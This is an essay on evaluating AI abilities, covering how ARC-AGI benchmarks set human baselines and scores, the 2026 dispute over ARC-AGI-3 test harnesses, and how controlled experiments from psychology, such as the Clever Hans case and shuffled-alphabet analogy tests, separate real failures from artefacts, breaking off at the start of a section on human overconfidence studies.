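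Estimates of the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 vary. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, put it at 66% in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, while the foundation's website gives 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that it is 53% or lower on the semi-private tasks, the ones used for the published AI scores, because an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it. These estimates may cover different sets of tasks, some easier than others.

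For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation tried 414 candidate games on 486 people. Ten people played each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. Games that failed went back to their developers for changes. The final collection has 135 games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private and reserved for the foundation's competition.

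ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players of the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The private games are harder by design, so the success rate on them is probably lower.

Requiring two solvers out of ten lets through some tasks that very few people can do. If only one person in ten could solve a task, at least two of ten participants would still solve it about 26% of the time. But the test results may also understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they had a reason to abandon a hard task and look for an easier one.

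### How the designers used AI failures

The designers used AI results mainly to choose the kind of task. For five years, language models that answered without a separate reasoning stage did badly on ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, began to solve its puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but added puzzles that require the solver to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. When models improved at those too, the foundation moved to games, in which a player also has to explore and discover the goal. Before the preview games came out, Kamradt told Scientific American that no AI system had beaten a single level in internal tests.

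*ARC-AGI-3* says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", which is why the foundation keeps making new versions.

The designers test each game with a program that plays at random, and beyond the introductory level they want it to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. They also check that each game differs from the others. The selection procedure in the paper doesn't remove a game because a language model has beaten it, so, unlike the selection of the 160 tasks, it doesn't force AI systems to score zero on every game. But the designers chose a format they already knew current systems handled badly, so the low scores at launch were no surprise.

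### How an ARC-AGI-3 score works

A system that finishes a level gets a score for how few actions it used:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

In the paper's example, the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, so it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The designers square the ratio because they think half credit would be too generous for that. A system that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score over 100% on a level, up to a limit of 115%.

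In practice, ARC Prize would stop the system in this example before it finished. To save money, it stops a system in official tests once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, here 50, and an unfinished level scores zero. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average over all games.

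The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. ARC Prize first used the second-best person's count, but found that in one game a lucky early choice could set a baseline that a good player could not match. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 80 actions. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is 40. A system that takes 60 actions scores 44%. With the second-best person as the baseline, it would have scored 25%. In practice, switching to the median raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

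Under either rule, the six people who failed don't affect the baseline. If ARC Prize scored all ten people by the same formula, they would average about 36% on this level. A system that scores 100% has matched a typical successful player, which is much better than a typical player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

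In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called the contrast ARC Prize drew at launch, between 100% for people and under 1% for AI, "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would give the result they wanted. The criticism is fair for the human figure, because the designers' choice of games and baseline guaranteed the 100%. It is weaker for the AI figure. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, and a finished level earns at least 4% of its full credit, so the model must have failed levels carrying at least 87.5% of the total weight. Without the squaring, each finished level would have counted for at most five times as much, and the model would have scored at most 2.5%.

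### The scores so far

The next table shows how scores on the two versions of the puzzles rose. The competition winners were tested on a private set of tasks with strict limits on computing power, so their scores are not closely comparable with those of the commercial models.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | |
| 2024 | Best competition result | 53.5% | |
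| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% | |
| April 2025 | o3 (released version) | | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

OpenAI had trained the preview of o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It scored 87.5% using 172 times as much computing as in its low-compute run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* described Google's Gemini Deep Think reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 as a surprise, but still predicted that no system would ever pass 95%. It argued that some puzzles may have more than one reasonable answer, so even a perfect solver would have to guess which one the designers wanted. A later ARC-AGI-2 score of 95.8% suggests that few of the puzzles are ambiguous in this way, or that models have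 learned which answers the designers prefer.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows a model each grid, passes its action to the game and controls what the model can see next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. For each score in the following table, ARC Prize either ran the test on the semi-private games or published the score on its own results page.

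| Date (2026) | System | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not stated | 72.4% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 97.5% |
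| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | not stated | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | not stated | 100.0% |

The last four scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one figure for each model and doesn't name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other high scores may come from that harness too. The rise from 62.7% to 100% is therefore not a reliable measure of two months of progress.

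Developers have also published their own scores, mostly on the 25 public games. For example, a system called Tycho is listed at 100% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize leaves such results off its official leaderboard because anyone can study the public games and build the solutions into a harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

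### The dispute over the harness

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

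ARC Prize kept its harness plain because it wanted to compare all models under the same conditions and worried that people who build a harness would put their own solutions into it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

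In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Kamradt said he accepts whatever a company puts behind its public programming interface as general, because it has to serve many kinds of customer. He doesn't accept instructions or tools that somebody adds in front of the interface to help with these games. By that standard, OpenAI's two settings should count because they are ordinary features that any customer can turn on, but the Duke harness should not.

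In September ARC Prize announced that it would report results from both harnesses. The choice of harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", but 62.7% with maximum effort on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

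The Standard harness is better for comparing models, since it works the same way for every model. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were just thinking and don't have to rely on notes.

### What the rapid rises show

Scores took more than four years to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. If we accept Chollet's definition, the faster rise could mean that AI systems have become much better at learning new things, or that the tasks are no longer new to them.

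The designers believe that the second explanation accounts for part of the rise on the two puzzle versions. The official test puzzles are private but resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in a private one will be new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports evidence from a test of Gemini 3. ARC puzzle files represent colours as numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's code.

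This shows that Gemini 3 was trained on ARC data, but not how much that raised its score or whether Google included the data deliberately. The puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could have picked up the colour code from web pages and software about them. ARC's designers say that the data may have been included incidentally.

The private games in ARC-AGI-3 have different mechanics and harder combinations than the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. But companies could still train models on games in the same general style. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. It also reports that Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game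 with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used. Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be due to chance, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. The most likely explanation is that Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar games in general and improved more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but a few games are not enough to measure the two gains separately.

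Scores on one version have been a poor guide to scores on the next. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small had 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. GPT-5.6 had 92.5% and 7.8%. If high scores on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles reflected a broad ability to learn new rules, we would expect these models to do better on ARC-AGI-3's games. Some of the difference arises because the games add demands such as exploration and long sequences of moves, and for GPT-5.6 some of it came from the harness. A correct answer to a grid puzzle also doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. Researchers have tested this by asking models to state the rule they used.

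The number of actions is also a narrower measure than the efficiency Chollet defined in 2019. It counts only the practice a system gets inside the game, whereas Chollet's definition also counts what the system knew beforehand. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to keep their advantage here. But a model that had trained on thousands of similar games would need few actions without being an efficient learner in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize can't measure that training because it takes place inside the companies.

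Even so, the results count against some confident predictions about the limits of current methods. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, told Push to Talk that he didn't expect large companies to solve ARC-AGI-3 with more data and computing power, and that it would take a completely new kind of system. At the time, the leading models scored below 1%. Astra's score on the Standard harness a few months later suggests he was wrong, unless OpenAI made an undisclosed break with its earlier methods. Sol's improvement in July also shows that some of the apparent inability to learn came from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning.

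### The objection that the target keeps moving

Some people dismiss the series as moving the goalposts. Whenever AI systems master one version, the designers look for something else that they fail, so there will always be a gap to report. In 2019, Chollet discussed an older form of this complaint, the writer Pamela McCorduck's observation that each time a machine learned to do something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet defended the critics, arguing that a chess program shows the intelligence of the people who wrote it, so the critics were right to deny the machine credit and ask for a different test.

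The foundation's more direct reply to the charge that it aims at current weaknesses is that it wants to find the weaknesses that remain. Kamradt told Scientific American that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. By that definition, one kind of task that people can do and AI systems can't is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, however the designers found the task, but passing a test doesn't show that AGI has arrived. The foundation said at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

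The reply works when the question is whether AI can do everything people can, but it doesn't support claims about how far AI is from that point. AI systems scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but the gap could have been small or very large, because the designers had looked for a format that would produce a low score. The scores then rose quickly, which suggests that this particular gap was smaller than it looked.

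The reply also depends on what "people can do" means. For ARC-AGI-3, it means that at least two of about ten people finished each game. The 12 of 14 people who failed bp35 don't lack general intelligence. No individual is known to have finished all 135 games, so requiring an AI system to solve every one would hold it to a higher standard than any person is known to have met. A fairer standard would be the number of games that one ordinary person can finish.

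The requirement that people can do the tasks may be harder to keep in the next version. ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities. The foundation checked earlier tasks by inviting members of the public to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre, but few of them would come up with an important invention in that time.

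## What a failure on a hard case shows about an ability

An AI system that fails a task may lack the ability being tested, or it may have the ability and fail for another reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled after OpenAI changed how the test software handled the model's reasoning and old messages, so some of its earlier failures were due mostly to the software.

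Adversarial selection finds failures but doesn't explain them. Testing a hypothesis adversarially means thinking of other explanations for a result and adding control conditions to test them. If the tester whose system lost track of a ball under ten cups writes more shuffling problems and keeps the ones the system fails, his test gets harder but he learns nothing about the cause. If he suspects that the system misreads the word "swap", he can describe the same shuffles in other words. A large improvement would show that the wording caused many of the failures.

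### Clever Hans and the bouncing climber

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI evaluators should learn how to design controls from psychologists who study animals and infants. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and recognise composers, answering by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans still answered correctly when the trainer was away. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

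The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer, and with questioners whose faces Hans couldn't see. Hans failed both tests. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that the horse had been watching people's faces and stopping his taps when their expressions changed slightly. People made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst could not suppress his own.

Pfungst exposed Hans by working out what besides arithmetic could produce the right answers and then removing it. Harder sums would not have done this, because a questioner who knew the answer would still have given it away.

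Finding the right control can take years. In 2007, researchers showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed the circle up, and in another a square pushed it down. Infants as young as six months nearly always reached for the triangle afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the infants preferred a helper to a hinderer. The researchers had already checked whether infants simply liked upward movement and found no clear preference.

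In 2012 another group, led by D. Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill with the triangle's help, but not in the episode with the square. The group added the bounce to one episode, the other, or both. Infants tended to choose the character from the episode with the bounce, and split evenly when both episodes had it. J. K. Hamlin, who had led the original study, replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that infants might not have recognised what the circle was trying to do in Scarf's version. A repeat of the original experiment by 37 laboratories, published in 2024, tested many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

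A control condition rules out only the explanation it was designed to address, as the 2007 group found. It can also introduce a new reason to fail. Hamlin raised this objection to Scarf, and AI researchers have had much the same argument about analogies.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string problems like this one to study how people make analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training in it.

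But the alphabet appears constantly in the text that language models learn from, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by printing a made-up alphabet above each problem, with the usual 26 letters shuffled so that n came right after t and s right after c. If b f z t becomes b f z n, because n follows t, then p d i c should become p d i s. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most of these problems.

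Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version with 263 people and three OpenAI models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell, especially with symbols. The difference between people and models shrank on harder problems, which might also reverse the letters or insert distracting ones. With three of these complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

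Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models had understood the new alphabets by asking them which letter came before or after a given one. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. Most of its failures therefore had some cause other than misunderstanding the new order.

They found a similar weakness in digit matrices, a type of puzzle that Webb and colleagues had invented for their study. The solver sees a three-by-three grid with one blank cell, normally at the bottom right, and has to work out what belongs there.

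| | Original puzzles | Blank in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 beat people on the original puzzles but fell far behind them when the blank moved, even though it could locate the blank in all nine positions. Using symbols in the puzzles made almost no difference. Whether GPT-4's ability appeared robust or fragile therefore depended on which change a tester tried.

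In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that problems with shuffled alphabets also test counting, because the solver must convert letters into positions in a list, and that language models count badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. It usually wrote code to look up the letters' positions, though nobody told it to. Many of its wrong answers followed a different but valid rule, as many of people's do.

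Lewis and Mitchell rejected the explanation because nobody needs to know that t is the ninth letter of the made-up alphabet to see that n comes after it. Their check on neighbouring letters supports this, since GPT-4 could usually find the next letter without code. But the code result is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of analogical ability, because looking up the positions of letters doesn't reveal which rule to apply.

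The comparison with code also changed more than one thing. In the condition without code, Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only its answer. In the condition with code, the model usually wrote out its reasoning as well. Either the code or the reasoning could have produced the improvement, and a condition with reasoning but no code would have helped separate their effects.

These experiments used models that are several generations old. Newer models have much less trouble, at least with counting, if they can reason first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on five letter-counting questions, asking each model every question 100 times. The models averaged 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with high reasoning. On one question, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to all 100.

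Results on analogies are more mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies involving the meanings of words, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. According to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two open models could usually replace the last letter of a string with its successor after seeing two examples, but had more trouble replacing the first letter with its predecessor. Both letter tasks used the ordinary alphabet, so the difference could arise because people write the alphabet forwards much more often than backwards.

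### Predicting failures from how a model learned

Where Lewis and Mitchell started with a task and varied it, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, started with how developers train language models, which is largely by having them predict the next word in internet text. They expected a model trained this way to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common online, even when neither affects what the correct answer is.

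They based this prediction on Bayes' rule. Given some input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is the probability of that output as ordinary text. If the task is to decode a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message. P(input | output) should be zero for every other sentence, so P(output) shouldn't matter. A model's estimates are imperfect, however. Suppose it rates "chanted" as nine times as good a match for some coded letters as "changed", but "changed" is twenty times as likely in that sentence. It will then choose "changed". GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

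McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages whose wording was likely and 13% of those whose wording was unlikely. It scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and under 3% on all the others. We would expect a person who can decode a shift of 13 to manage a shift of 12, because the method is the same.

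The researchers chose tasks that they expected the models to find hard, so the low scores alone reveal little about ability, much less than the differences in score between versions of the same task. A cipher that shifts letters by 12 is no more complicated than one that shifts them by 13, and the researchers predicted which would be harder for a language model. They don't claim that models are incapable of the harder version. They also accept that other kinds of statistical training might have the same effect, so the results don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

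In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Both scores were higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller. But most of the differences in score between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters.

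Two scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1-preview was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these scores don't describe current systems, but researchers can test the same prediction on any model that still makes mistakes.

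### Correct answers with the wrong rule

A correct answer can also be misleading, as it was with Clever Hans. Mitchell's group tested o3, Claude and Gemini on ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles in which each puzzle concerns one concept, such as inside and outside. The group asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models.

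If a person and a model each got 80% of the grids right, they would get the same score on a test that scored only the grids. But at these rates, the person would have found the intended rule on 72% of the puzzles and the model on 56%.

In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 ignored orientation and stated a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to give the correct grid. Gemini's rule for the same puzzle used properties of the numbers that stood for colours. People see the colours themselves, so they had no such numbers. Mitchell reports that the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, whether right or wrong, which is some evidence that the models were using those rules.

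Some of the unintended rules fitted every example, so it seems harsh to call them errors. They still matter for predicting what a model will do on other puzzles, where a rule about colour codes and a rule about orientation will give different answers.

The group also gave the models pictures instead of numbers, and the models did badly. In some cases, though, the models stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid because they misjudged its size. Scoring only the grids would overrate the models on the numerical version and underrate them on the pictures.

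### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular test). The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand that the toy still exists. Many later researchers have argued that babies this young do understand this, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

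Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary demand makes a task harder but is unrelated to the ability the task should measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds an auxiliary demand for reading comprehension, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

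Researchers compared pairs of methods for testing the same ability in 13 open models. To test grammar, for example, they asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence with "chairs". They also checked, without asking a question, which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. For digit matrices, they compared having the model write the answer with having it choose the answer from a list.

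The models generally did better with the less demanding method, and in most cases the gap was wider for smaller models. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten stages of its training, the less demanding methods also detected its abilities earlier in training. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in a larger model may therefore have been present in a smaller one that failed because of the demands of the test. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, so current commercial models probably have much less trouble with a question about grammar.

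Evaluators who compare people and machines also have to consider whether both face the same demands. The psychologist Chaz Firestone wrote in 2020 about performance and competence in such comparisons, and Hu and Frank cite his work on making them "species-fair". Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string study was only partly fair in this sense. They expected people to take 20 to 30 minutes over 14 problems, but the models had to answer immediately. People also solved a practice problem and saw its solution. The researchers tried giving the models similar instructions with a worked example, but the models did better with a shorter prompt that didn't include one.

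They defend asking the models for immediate answers on the grounds that Webb and colleagues made their original claim about simple prompts of this kind. That is a good reason to test the claim the same way, but it means the study compared people who had time to think with models that did not. A model that reasons first might have done better.

A defender of AI can also use auxiliary demands to excuse any failure, because almost every task requires several abilities and whichever one failed can be called auxiliary. Webb and colleagues treated counting as auxiliary, while Lewis and Mitchell thought that following an unfamiliar order was part of the ability they were testing. To avoid this problem, evaluators can say in advance which demands are auxiliary and then remove them. If the score doesn't improve, those demands don't explain the failure. The distinction may not matter to a customer,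 since she can't use an ability that never shows up in practice.

Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake and treat too many failures as proof of inability. *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, a 2022 paper by the AI researcher Samuel Bowman, urges caution in reporting how language systems fail. Results on shift ciphers show why. A claim in late 2024 that language models could decode only the most common shifts would have been true of GPT-4 but false of o1-preview, which was already available. A report of a failure should state which model was tested, the model's date and whether it could reason before answering.

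### Would people pass the same test?

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look different in length because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. They still look different after the viewer has measured them. A tester who used only drawings like this could report that people cannot compare lengths, although they do it well in most other situations.

Reasoning has similar traps. Suppose a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Hu and Frank tested models on problems like this. The larger models gave the tempting answer much more probability than the correct one. The small models gave the correct answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but gave other answers even more. A test made only of these traps could rank a weak model above a strong one.

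If such mistakes don't show that people lack reasoning, similar mistakes don't show that AI systems lack it. One reply is that people can catch their mistakes when they slow down, and Lewis and Mitchell suggest this may explain why people coped better with the strange alphabets. But newer models also count letters better when they reason first. A fair test would give people and AI systems the same chance to check their answers.

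Failures that people share also don't show a gap between people and machines. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, divide models' failures in basic reasoning into those that arise because a model lacks a skill people have and those that reproduce human biases. For instance, both people and models can change their answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. But earlier versions of a piece of information interfere with models' recall of the latest version much more than with people's, so this failure does count against models in a comparison with humans.

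### Fodor's case for adversarial tests

In *Line Goes Up?*, James Fodor accepts that adversarial tests are deliberately hard for language models but argues that they still reveal more than benchmarks do. Developers try to score well on popular benchmarks, and the questions often end up in training data, so a high score may show only that a model has learned the test. GPT-4, for example, scored 65% on one set of public physics questions but 26% on newly generated ones. But if a model understands a problem, its answer should stay the same when someone changes an irrelevant detail.

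His best evidence comes from experiments with a control. For example, researchers had found that language models were better than human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. In a follow-up study, the lead author and two colleagues trained models on neuroscience articles with all the characters in reverse order, and these models did just as well. The models were probably not using what a human expert gets from reading an abstract.

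In another experiment, the older model BERT learned to solve logic problems almost perfectly. The researchers then drew new problems from the same space by a slightly different method, and its score on the harder ones fell close to chance. BERT had been relying on statistical patterns created by the method used to generate its training problems. Without the second set, the researchers would have had good reason to think that it had learned logic.

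These cases support Fodor's view that a single benchmark score is weak evidence of a general ability, but they don't show that adversarial tests predict a system's performance in practice any better. Fodor criticises benchmark designers for rarely checking whether their scores predict performance on real tasks, and adversarial tests need the same check. A model that gets an arithmetic problem wrong when an irrelevant sentence is added might make that kind of mistake often in practical use, or almost never.

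His argument that reasoning models have the same weaknesses is also less well supported. When he wrote in February 2025, he considered them too new for any significant evaluations to have been published, so he relied largely on how he thought they worked. One result he cites points to an improvement. Adding irrelevant information to arithmetic problems lowered some models' scores by up to 65 percentage points, but lowered o1-preview's by 17.

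Later work found larger differences between models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) describes tests of causal reasoning in which researchers made the content abstract, added irrelevant text, or changed whether the model reasoned before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed in any of the eight conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less consistent, especially when it had to answer without reasoning first. Evidently, not all language models share this weakness.

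### When a failure is strong evidence

How much a failure should change our minds depends on how often a system that has the ability would fail anyway. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a system without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If a system with the ability would also fail half the time because the format is confusing, a failure raises the probability that the system lacks the ability from 50% to only about 66%. Good controls make such failures rarer. If a system with the ability would fail just 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability to 95%.

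The failure should be systematic. The system with the cups scored 10%, which is what guessing would give. Suppose each problem had ten swaps, every swap moved the ball, and the system followed each one correctly 80% of the time. It would get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so a system with a fairly good grasp of swaps could get nearly the same score as one with none. The tester can tell them apart by using fewer swaps. With two swaps, the system that follows each one correctly 80% of the time would score about 64%, while the one that guesses would still score about 10%.

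A failure found by searching for weaknesses is a reason to form a hypothesis, which then needs testing on new problems. Suppose a tester searches for a week and finds that a system loses track of cups when they are moved. If he tried 200 kinds of problem, and each had a 1% chance of making a capable system fail through some quirk of wording, he had an 87% chance of finding at least one such failure. To test his hypothesis, he could predict that the system will also lose track of people who change rooms or files that move between folders, and write those problems before seeing any of the system's answers.

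The failure should persist when the format changes but the ability being tested stays the same. The tester could avoid the word "swap", list the moves in a table, or let the system write down the ball's position after each move. If the score rises from 10% to 95% when the system can take notes, it can follow the ball, but only with notes. Needing notes would still limit a system that has to answer immediately.

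Finally, to claim that the system lacks something people have, the tester needs to show that people succeed under the same conditions. The adults scored 97% on the cups task, but they may have drawn the cups on paper or reread the description. If their score fell to 30% when they had to answer after one reading, most of the apparent gap would have come from the difference in conditions.

A failure that meets all these conditions supports a claim about the kinds of task on which the tester found it. If the system also loses track of people and files, the tester can say that it doesn't reliably follow changes of location in a written description. These failures don't yet show that the system cannot reason, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't show that people cannot see.

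## How task selection changed findings about human overconfidence

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In experiments during the 1970s and 1980s, people regularly seemed to overestimate their knowledge, and textbooks came to present overconfidence as a basic feature of human judgement. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that this finding depended on how experimenters chose their questions. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew questions at random from a defined set, the overconfidence almost disappeared.

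### Sampling situations as well as people

Their experiment followed a principle of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who objected that his colleagues carefully chose the people they tested but not the tasks. An experimenter who shows one drawing to 1,000 people can learn how people in general see that drawing, but not how well they see other things. To learn that, she would also need to sample the things people look at. Brunswik's approach, which he called representative design, requires experimenters to sample tasks from the environment to which they will apply their conclusions.

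He also distrusted the standard laboratory method of changing one feature and holding the rest constant, because features occur together in ordinary life. A distant object, for example, usually looks smaller and less distinct than a near one, and people learn to use such regularities as cues. An experimenter who breaks the regularity makes a normally useful cue misleading, so people's mistakes in the experiment are a poor guide to how well they see elsewhere.

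Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a 1944 study in which Brunswik tried to make the tasks more representative by taking them from a person's daily life. The experimenter interrupted a woman during her day and asked her, for example, which length was most conspicuous to her at that moment. Brunswik admitted that these situations might not represent life perfectly, but he thought they did so better than any laboratory design could.

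### How experimenters measured overconfidence

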